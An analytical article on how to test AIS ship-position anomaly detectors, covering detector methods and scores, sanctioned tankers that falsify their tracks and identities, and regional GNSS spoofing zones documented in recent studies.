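# Testing AIS anomaly detectors against adversaries who adapt: what documented ship-position spoofing shows

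## AIS records, how they become false, and how detectors look for it

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio system that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course to anyone within range. It was created to help ships avoid collisions, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, requires it on passenger ships and on other ships above 300 gross tons. Governments and companies that follow oil cargoes now also use the broadcasts to track ships around the world, which gives some operators a reason to falsify them. One response is to use anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag records outside physical limits or normal traffic patterns. These detectors are hard to test, partly because of the AIS message itself.

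### What a message contains and who receives it

*Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026) defines the AIS message format. It is the current standard from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio. A standard position report is 168 bits long. Thirty bits hold the MMSI, a nine-digit number meant to identify the sender, and 55 hold longitude and latitude, in steps of a ten-thousandth of a minute of arc (about 18 centimetres of latitude). The rest cover speed, course, heading, rate of turn, a status such as "at anchor" or "aground", the second of the minute at which the ship fixed its position, and data for managing the radio link. A large ship sends a report every 2 to 10 seconds under way and normally every three minutes at anchor. It sends its name, call sign and voyage details separately, every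 six minutes.

The position normally comes from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver, which uses GPS, Galileo and similar systems, known together as GNSS. The receiver computes a fix and the AIS transponder broadcasts it. An AIS position is therefore what one receiver computed, or what somebody made the transponder send, and no independent measurement confirms it.

Nearby ships and shore stations receive the broadcasts directly. The land-based network used in *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) typically receives them out to about 200 km. Farther from the coast, satellites collect AIS, and the standard includes a separate message for satellite reception, which ships outside shore coverage send every three minutes. Data companies merge these feeds and resell them. When choosing a source, Winkel and colleagues found that some providers filter out implausible records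 before reselling the data, which makes it less useful for studying those records.

None of the 168 bits in an AIS position report holds a signature. Each transmission carries a checksum to catch transmission errors, but any sender can compute it. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that any transmitter can also put any number in the MMSI field. *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes a September 2024 trial of signed messages, in which the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland sent a signature on a separate channel and verified it with test equipment aboard a ship. The ship's own equipment could not read the signature, and no other ship's equipment can today. An officer on a nearby bridge can still check a reported ship by eye or on radar, but an analyst looking at a data feed from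 another continent cannot.

### Four ways a record goes wrong

People in shipping use the word "spoofing" for quite different things. IALA, the intergovernmental organisation for marine aids to navigation, reports that speakers at a March 2026 seminar acknowledged that there is no unified international definition and no common data repository (*Report on the Digital@Sea International Seminar*, 2026). The differences matter for testing because a detector that finds one kind of false record can be useless against another.

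Outside interference is one cause of false AIS records. In GNSS spoofing, counterfeit satellite signals make a ship's receiver compute a false position, which its AIS then broadcasts, possibly without the crew noticing. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) cites spoofing in the eastern Mediterranean during 2023 and 2024 that made more than 100 ships appear to be at airports at the same time. Jamming instead drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. This usually leaves a gap in the AIS data, or reports at irregular intervals, and a detector that examines only positions has nothing to examine.

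Self-spoofing is a ship's deliberate falsification of its own AIS position or identity, while the navigation equipment on board may be working perfectly well. A tanker that US forces later seized off Venezuela broadcast a position off Guyana while satellite images placed it near Venezuela, an oil analyst told the magazine in Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*. (The "dark fleet" is the set of tankers that carry sanctioned oil and hide their ownership, identity or movements.)

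Using another ship's identity is a form of self-spoofing, but the reported position may be correct. If ship A sends its reports under ship B's MMSI, a shore display shows B at A's location. Motion checks may find nothing odd, at least until B transmits as well.

Faults can also produce irregular records, called artefacts, without anyone trying to deceive. In December 2025, a ship's reported position off Fort Lauderdale, Florida, jumped back to the port it had left, which Winkel and colleagues classify as an artefact. Park and colleagues describe two other common faults. Several ships may share one MMSI because of a configuration error or a reused transponder, so a track built from that number jumps between them. A relay may also resend an old report with a new timestamp, making the ship appear to travel backwards.

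A single odd track usually does not show which of these happened. Park and colleagues stress that an irregularity in one ship's record could come from a duplicated MMSI, a communication fault, a bad sensor or ordinary operations, and that AIS data alone cannot show which.

### The main kinds of detector

A 2022 review by Wolsing and colleagues, which Park and colleagues cite, sorted 44 articles on AIS anomaly detection into ten groups of methods. For testing, sorting detectors by the evidence they rely on is more useful and gives about four kinds.

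The simplest detectors apply physical rules. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, ran three such rules over AIS data from more than 367,000 ships, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The rules flagged speeds above 60 knots (large commercial ships run well below 30), positions on land, and positions several kilometres from where the ship was predicted to be. The last rule used a Kalman filter, a standard navigation tool that estimates a ship's position and velocity, predicts its next position by assuming constant speed and heading, measures the distance from that prediction to the next reported position, and then corrects the estimate with the report. Only violations sustained over time counted as an episode. The rules found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships. Departures from the predicted path accounted for 52% of them,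 excessive speed for 45%, and positions on land for 3%.

Rules like these need no training data, and an analyst can see at once why a record tripped one. They miss small or brief displacements, and they cannot identify a cause. They also produce many false alarms on raw data. Winkel and colleagues found that comparing consecutive positions made many ships appear to jump, partly because some records carry placeholder MMSIs shared by more than one ship.

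A model of normal traffic compares each ship with what ships usually do in a given place, instead of applying fixed limits. For *GeoTrackNet* (2019), Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues trained a neural network on data from a receiving station at Ushant, off the western tip of Brittany. The data covered two three-month periods of 2017, with more than 4.2 million messages each. They sorted positions, speeds and courses into bins (about a kilometre, one knot and five degrees wide), and the network estimated how probable each report was, given the ship's earlier ones.

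Low probability alone is a poor alarm, because in a stretch of sea with little or complicated traffic the network finds everything improbable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared each report with others from the same grid cell and counted it as abnormal if it fell in the lowest tenth. One abnormal report means little, so the detector works out how many runs of them chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{NFA} = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

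Here $T$ is the number of reports in the track, $T(T+1)/2$ is the number of unbroken segments in it, $p$ is 0.1, and the sum is the probability that at least $k$ of a segment's $n$ reports are abnormal by chance. NFA stands for "number of false alarms". For example, a four-hour track with a report every ten minutes has $T=24$ and 300 segments. If five reports in a run of six are abnormal, the sum is about 0.000055 and the NFA is about 0.017. The detector flags the track if any segment's NFA is below a chosen threshold.

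On a test set of cargo ships and tankers, GeoTrackNet flagged 25 tracks, and AIS experts judged one of them a false alarm. This is weak evidence that it can detect false records, because Nguyen and colleagues had removed erroneous positions and speeds beforehand. The detector was therefore flagging odd voyages, such as a double U-turn or a cargo ship that went to sea and came straight back. They also had no ground truth (independent knowledge of what the ships did), which they say ruled out measuring accuracy or a false-alarm rate. The number of odd tracks that went unflagged is unknown. They had also lowered the threshold step by step to reduce false positives while keeping the true detections. If they did that on the same tracks, the count overstates the detector's performance.

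Physical rules and models of each ship's normal track cannot distinguish a hostile signal from a broken transponder. Checking whether several ships show errors together can do so fairly well, since faults tend to affect ships one at a time and a false satellite signal covers an area. Winkel and colleagues kept a suspicious jump only if at least two ships had jumped from the same area to nearly the same spot. Raymaker and colleagues drew a line between the last good position before each episode and the first good one after it, then looked for places where the lines of different ships crossed. Park and colleagues removed duplicated identities and retransmitted reports, then grouped what remained by place and time. They treated gaps in reporting as evidence alongside distorted tracks, which lets their method detect jamming.

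These tests discard anything confined to one ship, which all three groups accept because their target is regional interference. That nearly rules the tests out for finding dark-fleet tankers, since they would discard a tanker falsifying only its own position. Artefacts can also pass the tests when they affect several ships from one area. Winkel and colleagues saw detections around Amsterdam recur daily and suspect that back-to-port jumps contribute.

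The remaining kind of evidence comes from outside the message. Radar and satellite images can show whether a ship is where it reports itself to be. According to Scientific American, the company TankerTrackers.com looks for tankers in satellite images and compares what it finds with their AIS positions. The radio signal is also evidence, because every transmitter has small hardware imperfections that mark its signal, and editing the message does not change them. Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded AIS signals at the Istanbul Strait over 13 days and stored examples from known ships. For each later transmission they measured the distance to the stored examples, then added up the evidence over a stream of transmissions under one MMSI until it crossed a threshold. The method checks a ship's identity, so it cannot detect a ship that sends a false position from its own transmitter under its own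 MMSI.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a tester has 1,000 tracks and knows that 100 of them are false. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tracks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine tracks | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

In an example with 1,000 tracks, 100 of them false, a detector flags 80 false tracks and 45 genuine ones. Its detection rate, the share of false tracks it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine tracks it flags, is 5% (45 of 900). Its precision, the share of flagged tracks that are false, is 64% (80 of 125). Precision depends on the mix of tracks as well as on the detector, and it drops quickly when false tracks are rarer than the one in ten assumed here.

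Most detectors give each track a score, and the tester chooses the threshold a score must reach to raise an alarm. All three numbers describe performance at one threshold, while two common measures, AUROC and AUPRC, cover every threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a random false track scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 90,000 possible pairs of a false and a genuine track, and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the detector ranks 85,500 of them correctly. However, AUROC also gives weight to thresholds with false-alarm rates that no coast guard would tolerate. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of false tracks, 0.1 here, so an AUPRC means little unless that share is reported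 with it.

In the Istanbul study, the detector's score depended heavily on what it checked. Abdul Razak and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.956 for transmitters new to the system, tested at least ten days after it had stored its examples. At one working threshold, the detection rate was 88.8% and the false-alarm rate 5.3%. They then tested known ships that claimed another known ship's MMSI. Checking whether the transmitter belonged to any known ship gave an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, because every transmitter did. Checking whether it belonged to the ship whose MMSI it was using gave 0.991.

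Detector results also depend on the unit counted. Abdul Razak and colleagues scored runs of 50 transmissions and gave every ship equal weight. Raymaker and colleagues counted the share of ships flagged at 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and found a median below 0.1%. A false-alarm rate per message or per day would be different, so comparing figures across papers without checking the unit can be misleading.

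All of these scores were measured on records that had already been collected. That is probably good enough for plain faults, because nobody chooses how a broken transponder misbehaves, and last year's faults are a reasonable guide to next year's. But an operator hiding a cargo chooses what false data to send and can change it. At the IALA seminar, Ed Wendlandt of the maritime radio standards body RTCM said that AIS spoofing had moved from simple manipulation to sophisticated, coordinated activity, with sanctions evasion among its purposes. The 0.991 from Istanbul rests on the assumption that an adversary edits the digits of a message and does not try to imitate another ship's transmitter, a limit that Abdul Razak and colleagues state themselves. Any test of an AIS detector therefore has to establish how well its score predicts performance against people who can change their methods.

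## Describing the adversary: sanctioned tankers that falsify their tracks

Many kinds of ship falsify their own AIS data, including illegal fishing boats and smugglers, but the best-documented cases are tankers carrying Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil under Western sanctions. Testing a detector against these tankers requires what security engineers call a threat model, a written description of what the adversary wants, whom it has to deceive, and what it cannot do or cannot afford. The published cases contain enough detail to write one.

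The choice of cases matters because nobody has a full list of these ships. *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet* (Woon and Ong, Centre for International Law, Singapore), which uses information from September 2024, cites a range of 600 to 1,400. *Flags of Deceit* (Brunila, 2026) cites a later estimate of up to 1,942, of which Western governments had sanctioned 882. A tester who works from sanctions lists therefore sees only ships that some government has already noticed, and those may be the clumsier ones.

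### Whom a false track has to deceive

The tanker Hyperion is a useful case because its false positions appeared only around port approaches. The US, the EU and the UK sanctioned it in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. In AIS data from the preceding winter, Raymaker and colleagues found clusters of Hyperion's reported positions on land near Vladivostok, at times that matched its real voyages to China. Other ships in the same corridor showed no such errors, so a false satellite signal covering the area is an unlikely cause.

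Pilots, port staff and nearby crews could see the ship, so a false position would not have fooled them. Raymaker and colleagues conclude that such falsification targets distant regulators and commodity-tracking companies, which know the ship only through satellite AIS. The London defence institute RUSI similarly described manipulation along a new tanker route around Scotland and Ireland as an attempt to disguise transits and confuse the trackers, in a comment to a newspaper reproduced in RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026).

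The operator's gain depends on the trade. In the Gulf of Oman, sanctioned tankers transfer Russian crude to ships that no government has sanctioned, and false AIS data hides the meeting. The unsanctioned ship delivers the oil to India or China, and the sanctioned one returns to Russia sooner for its next cargo. This account comes from *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026), an article by Lloyd's List Intelligence, a maritime data company that sells spoofing detection.

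Sanctioned tankers are limited mainly by the physical need to load oil at a real terminal and move it through a hose, where people or a satellite camera can observe it. Enforcement limits them less. Woon and Ong found that free ship-tracking websites mostly show raw data without flagging manipulated signals, so a coastal state that relies on them may mistake a false track for a true one.

### Did false broadcasts replace silence?

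A tanker can disappear from tracking maps by switching off its AIS. The usual account is that operators began falsifying their transmissions instead because insurers, ports and classification societies (the bodies that certify a ship's condition) had come to treat silent ships as suspect. Raymaker and colleagues give this explanation, based on a sanctions website and a 2022 white paper from the data company IHS Markit. It is plausible, but the published evidence is patchy and some of it contradicts this account.

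Other sources give some evidence that switching off AIS drew attention by September 2024. In December 2023 the assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) listed improperly switching off AIS among the practices of the dark fleet. By September 2024, Seasearcher, a tracking platform that Lloyd's List Intelligence sells for compliance work, could detect AIS gaps and use them to suggest where a tanker had probably transferred oil to another ship, according to Woon and Ong, who used it on a free trial from the company.

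However, the IMO text lists false broadcasting alongside silence, so it is not evidence that one replaced the other. In *Dark Fleet Spoofing* (2025), the editor of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for robust satellite navigation, recalls that the people involved in the early days of AIS knew ships could falsify their broadcasts. They worried little because they thought false tracks would be easy to spot and would only invite enforcement. Instead, there were so many anomalies that few governments would spend the resources to pursue them.

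Tankers have also continued to switch off their AIS. Woon and Ong called this prevalent in some regions in 2024. In September 2026 Dark Fleet Watch (2026), a tracking site with no named author, logged eight gaps of four to eleven hours in the signals of seven sanctioned ships over two days. These gaps don't prove that the ships switched off their AIS, because a gap also appears when no receiver is in range. Some ships apparently go silent and also falsify their positions. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence accuses the tanker Pate of switching off its AIS and manipulating its navigation systems near the Russian port of Ust-Luga.

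The insurance part of the account also fits poorly with tankers that have no mainstream insurer. In a June 2024 survey of the waters around Singapore and Malaysia, Woon and Ong's student researchers found about 20 tankers with no cover from the International Group, an association of twelve major ship insurers. Most had no known classification either, and in many cases a classification society had withdrawn it. The operators of such tankers have little reason to care how mainstream insurers interpret an AIS gap. They still need ports and buyers, and perhaps a less demanding insurer, so the explanation could hold in a weaker form.

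Establishing the cause would require counting both gaps and false tracks for the same ships over several years, and comparing any change with the dates on which insurers or ports changed their rules. Raymaker and colleagues covered little more than two months. Lloyd's List Intelligence reports a significant rise in spoofing in 2025 but gives no matching figure for gaps. The safest reading is that operators use both gaps and false tracks, and that falsification has grown.

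A gap in AIS transmission is also weak evidence of sanctions evasion. In March 2026, when Iranian threats and fighting had largely halted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the Greek shipowner George Prokopiou sent at least five tankers through with their AIS off, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026). A detector that treats every gap as evasion would flag those ships too.

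### Two positions at once

The closest published link between a rule and a change in how tankers falsify their positions comes from the Black Sea in 2026. Turkish authorities had required ships passing through the Bosporus to transmit their positions. Some tankers then switched on AIS briefly to send their true position while keeping a separate false broadcast running. On 27 August the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop transmitted a position near the strait and, at the same time, another on the Turkish coast about 800 km away. The Financial Times reported the case in October, and FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) republishes a detailed account of the Financial Times story by the South Korean newspaper Chosun.

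At least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea, including the Pirop, used identical devices to send false positions, and six of them appeared in two places at once, according to the Ukrainian site h.ua in *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026). Waves and currents slightly shift the coordinates of even an anchored ship, but these tankers kept sending exactly the same ones. All the frozen positions dated from 08:13 UTC. The analyst Ollie Ballinger took the shared features as a sign that someone may be organising the falsification across the fleet.

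Several outlets carried the story, but they appear to draw on a single investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London, so they don't corroborate one another. The basic finding is still strong. One ship cannot be in two places at once, so at least one broadcast under the Pirop's identity was false. It is less certain that the spoofing was centrally organised, because operators who separately bought the same product would produce the same pattern. The Turkish rule is a good reason for the true broadcasts in the strait, but it does not explain why the false ones continued.

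The threat of drone attacks may explain this behaviour. Ukraine's government claimed in September to have attacked more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks, and h.ua reports that most of the tankers carried nets or metal structures to protect against drones. A research director at Lloyd's List Intelligence told the Financial Times that the behaviour was new among sanctioned tankers in the area and probably a response to both Ukrainian attacks and growing EU pressure.

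If that is right, these tankers have a second kind of observer to deceive. A compliance officer may review a voyage weeks later, with time to notice the contradiction. Someone planning an attack needs a position within hours, so a false broadcast can work against them even if an analyst exposes it the next day. A test therefore has to state how soon the detector's user needs an answer.

The double broadcasts also complicate data cleaning. If a tanker sends both under the same MMSI, the routine removal of duplicated identities could discard the records that show the falsification.

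### Crude tracks and simulated voyages

Lloyd's List Intelligence found more than 50 tankers a month manipulating their positions in 2025 off Malaysia, where tankers transfer Iranian, Venezuelan and Russian oil at sea before delivery to China. Its examples are easy to recognise on a map as tracks no real tanker would follow: one ship appears to stay at a fixed point, another to move in a perfect circle, and a third to go back and forth along a completely straight line.

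An obviously false track can still work because the operator may only need to hide where the ship is. An analyst who sees a track in a perfect circle knows that the reported position is false, but not the true position or which other tanker is alongside. Lloyd's List Intelligence notes that the number of untraceable tankers and the length of the episodes make individual transfers hard to identify.

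In the first half of 2025, at least 14 tankers broadcast false port calls at Khor al Zubair, Iraq, with tracks that resembled ordinary voyages to and from a berth. The US Treasury sanctioned those 14 tankers that December. Lloyd's List Intelligence estimates that nearly half of all voyages to the port in AIS data for those six months were probably simulated. It says that operators in the region commonly use this tactic to hide loadings of Iranian crude and refined products, and that most of the ships are small product tankers under 50,000 deadweight tonnes (the weight a ship can carry).

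A simulated voyage presumably serves as an alibi, since a tanker that seems to have called at an Iraqi port has an innocent explanation for its cargo. Such a voyage is harder to detect than a track that forms a perfect circle, because it is physically possible and looks like normal traffic. Simulated voyages also distort the record of normal traffic, so a model trained on that port's data would learn partly from false tracks.

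All of these counts warrant some caution. Lloyd's List Intelligence sells the detection that its article advertises, and it gains if customers think spoofing is widespread. The article does not explain how the company separated simulated port calls from real ones. Satellite imagery is the obvious way to check whether a ship was at a berth, but the Seasearcher platform included none when Woon and Ong tried it. The Treasury's sanctions show that the US government tied the 14 ships to illicit trade, but they do not by themselves confirm the false port calls. The "nearly half" refers to voyages rather than ships, and the article gives no total for the voyages.

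Raymaker and colleagues are university researchers with a published method, but their estimate is much less precise. They compared the MMSIs of ships with suspicious tracks against US, EU and UK sanctions lists and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that were probably self-spoofing. The lower figure requires at least 70% of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window to break a physical rule. The upper figure requires only one bad report. About 36% of all ships in the data had at least one report more than 5 km from the predicted position, so many of the 215 may have had only an ordinary fault.

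Even the upper figure could undercount falsification, because the rules detect only impossible movement and would miss a simulated voyage at normal speed through open water. This limitation may partly explain the gap between 16 ships worldwide over one winter and more than 50 a month off Malaysia alone, along with the different periods and populations (sanctioned ships in one case, tankers in the other). Neither number is a sound basis for deciding how many false tracks to include in a test.

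### False ship numbers

The MMSI is an unreliable identifier for these ships even when nobody falsifies it. Its first three digits represent the flag state, so a ship gets a new MMSI whenever it changes flag. Brunila found that the median ship among 797 sanctioned ships in the Russian fleet had three past flags, which implies about four MMSIs so far. A detector that builds a history for each MMSI loses that history at each change. Matching MMSIs to sanctions lists, as Raymaker and colleagues did, can also fail after a flag change. They also found other vessels using sanctioned ships' MMSIs, so a match may be an impersonator.

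A ship receives its IMO number when built and keeps it through every change of name and flag, so the number is supposed to identify the ship permanently. Lloyd's List Intelligence reports that operators now falsify it too, by using the numbers of scrapped tankers or tankers still in service, inventing new ones, and, recently, using the numbers of ships under construction. IMO numbers contain a check digit that exposes many invented ones. The check digit cannot expose a number that belongs to a real ship, so detecting a stolen number requires outside information, such as a record that the ship was scrapped.

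Ships can also trade identities. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026), republished from The i Paper, describes a tanker carrying Russian oil that drifts close to a fishing vessel. When the two separate, each appears on tracking systems as the other. Trackers call this manoeuvre a "handshake", and ships use it to avoid seizure at places such as the English Channel. Motion checks can detect little in such a swap, so checking the transmitter, as in the Istanbul study, suits it better.

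### How tactics follow enforcement

Flag changes are easier to date than false tracks, so they are a better record of how these operators respond to pressure. According to *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, by the Polish institute PISM, European states began insurance checks on tankers in the Baltic and North Seas and detained more than a dozen in EU waters between 2025 and 2026. A false flag became a particular liability because a ship with no valid registration is stateless and any navy may board it. In RNTF's view, statelessness was a stronger legal ground for seizing the tanker Skipper than its false broadcasts.

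In mid-June 2026 the British navy seized the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel, and the authorities set out to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false. The analytics company Windward found that no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil in the two months to early September (FleetLeaks, *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions*, 2026). Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 86 ships linked to the shadow fleet that joined the Russian register between the start of July and early October (FleetLeaks, *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace*, 2026).

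The move to Russian registration started before the seizure, which probably sped it up. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* dates a sharp rise in Russian registrations to late 2025 and early 2026, when friendly registries were closing and detentions were making false flags riskier. Whatever the seizure's effect, operators took only months to change how they identify their ships.

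According to RUSI, AIS manipulation increased along a route north of Scotland and west of Ireland as tankers shifted there from the English Channel. This is one comment without figures, and an increase would be expected with more of these tankers on the route. Even so, test data from the Channel in early 2026 would cover an area that part of the fleet has since left.

### What a test has to represent

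Most of the false tracks in a test should come from ships that never stop transmitting. A detector can score well on data full of transmission gaps and still miss a tanker that reports a normal voyage every few seconds, so silent ships should be scored separately. The test should also include both crude tracks, such as circles, and simulated voyages, with a separate score for each, because an average over the two would depend mostly on how many crude tracks the tester included.

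The detector should also get only the data its user would have. The remote observers whom these operators try to deceive have a commercial AIS feed and perhaps occasional satellite images. Including radar from a nearby patrol boat would make the test easier than the real task.

Most test cases should place one false track among ships that report their true positions, as in Hyperion's case. But a dozen of the Black Sea tankers showed the same frozen coordinates and the same time, so some cases should contain groups that share equipment. Handshake cases should contain pairs. A tanker may also falsify its track in an area where hostile signals disrupt satellite navigation. Ukraine's navy spokesman, whose country is a party to the war, claims that Russia distorts GPS in the Black Sea partly to protect these ships, according to United24 Media's *Russia ramps up GPS spoofing to conceal movements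 of shadow fleet*.

A description of the adversary for a detector meant to find hidden loadings in the Middle East Gulf might then read as follows. The operator of a small product tanker wants a buyer's compliance staff to believe that an Iranian cargo came from Iraq. The ship transmits throughout, and its false track shows plausible speeds and a call at a real port. No neighbouring ships help it. It cannot hide from workers at the terminal where it actually loads or from a satellite overhead. Once analysts have named the port used in the false track, the operator can switch to another.

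A description of the adversary in the Black Sea in autumn 2026 would differ in nearly every line, starting with the observer, who may be choosing targets. Each description also needs a date, because operators read the news and can change their methods. A detector that relies on coordinates frozen at 08:13 would have caught a dozen tankers in August, but since October their operators have been able to read why.

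## Describing the interference: false satellite signals that affect many ships

GNSS spoofing can affect several neighbouring ships at once, because their receivers pick up the same counterfeit signal. Unlike the operator of a sanctioned tanker who fakes its track, the crews of these ships have no say in what their false tracks show. The people transmitting the signal often seem to be aiming at drones or aircraft, and they probably have no interest in AIS detectors.

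Nobody adjusts these false records to get past a detector, which makes testing easier in one way. But the records arrive by the hundred from ships whose owners have nothing to hide, and they start and stop for military reasons that cannot be determined from AIS data. GPSPatron, a company that monitors such interference, counted more than 10,000 ships affected by malicious interference in the second quarter of 2025, eight times the first quarter's figure (cited in the European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026)).

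### Finding zones in a worldwide feed

The most detailed public measurement of regional spoofing is the Georgia Tech study by Raymaker and colleagues. They reasoned that a transmitter strong enough to override GPS over an area must leave the same pattern in AIS data, whatever the equipment or motive. Several ships within a limited area appear to move impossibly at the same time. The researchers searched for this pattern in two stages, using Spire Global's worldwide commercial feed for the winter of 2024–25.

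The first stage checks each ship separately, using the rules on speed, land positions and departure from the predicted path. Raymaker and colleagues first removed duplicate reports and any transmitter that never left a circle of half a kilometre, which excludes shore stations and permanently moored vessels. The Kalman filter restarts whenever a ship has been silent for more than seven minutes, because an old prediction is of little use. An episode begins when a ship meets the 70% threshold over half an hour, and ends after two hours without a violation.

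The 17,936 episodes lasted 31,328 hours in total, with a median of 40 minutes. More than half of the flagged ships had a single episode, while 213 had twenty or more.

The second stage tests whether episodes from different ships agree. A clustering algorithm groups the points where the lines drawn across different ships' episodes intersect. It requires at least five within 50 km, roughly the range at which the horizon blocks a ground transmitter. This left 31 zones, which Raymaker and colleagues call persistent, although nine show only one short burst of activity.

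### How good the evidence for the zones is

Raymaker and colleagues tried to rule out other causes at each step between the satellite and the data set. Solar storms shift positions by tens of metres and reflected signals by hundreds, both far below the study's 5 km threshold. Jamming leaves gaps instead of false tracks. Coordinated self-spoofing is unlikely because the median zone contained five types of ships from 30 flag states, and 72% of the ships showed the same pattern of displacement. The dozen Black Sea tankers with identical frozen coordinates would not fit this pattern.

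The exclusion of faults is the weakest of these, because agreement between ships does not rule out an artefact that several of them share. Winkel and colleagues suspect a shared artefact of this kind around Amsterdam. A defect in many ships' equipment, or in the handling of their data, could produce one.

Raymaker and colleagues then graded the zones by how much evidence pointed to spoofing.

| Grade | Zones | Evidence | Where |
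|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Distinctive pattern plus outside reports | Black Sea (4), East Asian seas (6), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz |
| Newly identified | 9 | Distinctive pattern only | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
| Suggestive | 9 | Weaker pattern, no outside reports | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

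The Gaza zone is one of the best-supported cases. Ships there seemed to jump together to Queen Alia airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. No mariner would believe that position, which is one reason to think the false signals were meant for air defence and affected the ships incidentally. In the Black Sea, between 902 and 2,297 ships were affected, depending on how strict the count is. One of them, the cruise ship *Astoria Grande*, appeared to sail in circles off Sochi while making its normal run to Istanbul and Trabzon.

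The middle grade, "newly identified", is much less certain. Several of the researchers assigned the grades by consensus, knowing which zone they were looking at. They put a zone off Norway in this grade although its displacements were irregular and it appeared only once, the same combination that put the Celtic Sea and Adriatic zones in the lowest grade. The grading can also be too cautious. One "newly identified" zone is centred on the coast near Kaliningrad, where Winkel and colleagues cite independent field observations of spoofing. The reported total of at least 22 spoofing zones includes nine that depend on these judgements, so 13 is the safer number.

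Nobody knows the true positions of these ships, so Raymaker and colleagues could not compute a false-alarm rate or a rate of missed spoofing. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, listed this as a concern. Three other checks partly make up for the missing rates.

The check in 22 busy ports tested whether the detector flags too many ships. The detector flagged 89 of about 90,600 ships there. Hamburg had the highest share, 0.8%, which Raymaker and colleagues traced to ships sharing an MMSI. These results are reassuring about dense traffic, but they measure false alarms only if the ports were free of spoofing. One of the ports was Hong Kong, which is near one of the corroborated zones. The detector flagged only 5 of the 5,900 ships there, and the check can't show whether the spoofing affected few ships calling at the port or the strict rules missed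 most of them.

A parameter sweep tested whether the zones depend on the chosen settings. Raising the distance threshold from 2 km to 10 km cut the number of episodes from 19,401 to 14,571, but all 31 zones remained at every value. Requiring 90% of reports to be bad, instead of 70%, left only 17 zones. Apart from that setting and one that restarted the filter after three minutes of silence, only zones with 12 or fewer ships disappeared, so the map is stable where traffic is heavy. This stability is weak evidence about the cause, since zones produced by a fault shared by many ships would also remain under these changes.

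Raymaker and colleagues also ran the program on free data from the US and Danish governments. It again found the two zones that those feeds cover well enough, in the Gulf of Mexico and near Copenhagen, so an error in Spire's processing is an unlikely explanation. But the public feeds carry the same broadcasts, so they don't help explain why the broadcasts were wrong.

The Gulf of Mexico zone is still puzzling. On 31 December 2024, the reported positions of almost 200 ships there jumped north-south and east-west by up to thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues suggest a coastal or airborne transmitter, perhaps a US military or coast guard test, and note that a solar storm came too late to be the cause. But the Canary Islands zone, on the other side of the Atlantic, also spiked that day, which a transmitter near Texas would not explain. This may be coincidence, but a fault tied to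 the date is worth checking for before the event is used as a known case of spoofing.

### The MSC Antonia grounding

On 10 May 2025 the 304-metre container ship *MSC Antonia*, sailing from Sudan, ran aground on shoals near Jeddah and was stuck for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped about, at one point to about 80 km inland in Saudi Arabia, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British centre that takes reports from merchant ships, had issued a warning the day before the grounding, JCtrans reports.

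*Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals gave the MSC Antonia's crew inaccurate positions. Windward reached a similar view. The ship's operator, MSC, had not confirmed this when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Tracking data can show that the reported position was false, but not what the officers on the bridge were relying on, so spoofing is a likely but unproven cause of the grounding.

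Better evidence exists that the interference was old. In the winter data, Raymaker and colleagues found ships near Port Sudan jumping onto straight lines that ran tens of kilometres out from the coast. The bulk carrier *Charmous* did so on 21 January 2025, and at least 11 ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The false lines follow the same latitude as the *MSC Antonia*'s, to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. Independent faults would hardly agree that closely, so one source probably operated on both dates. (Raymaker and colleagues put the interval at five months, but 21 January to 10 May is less than four.)

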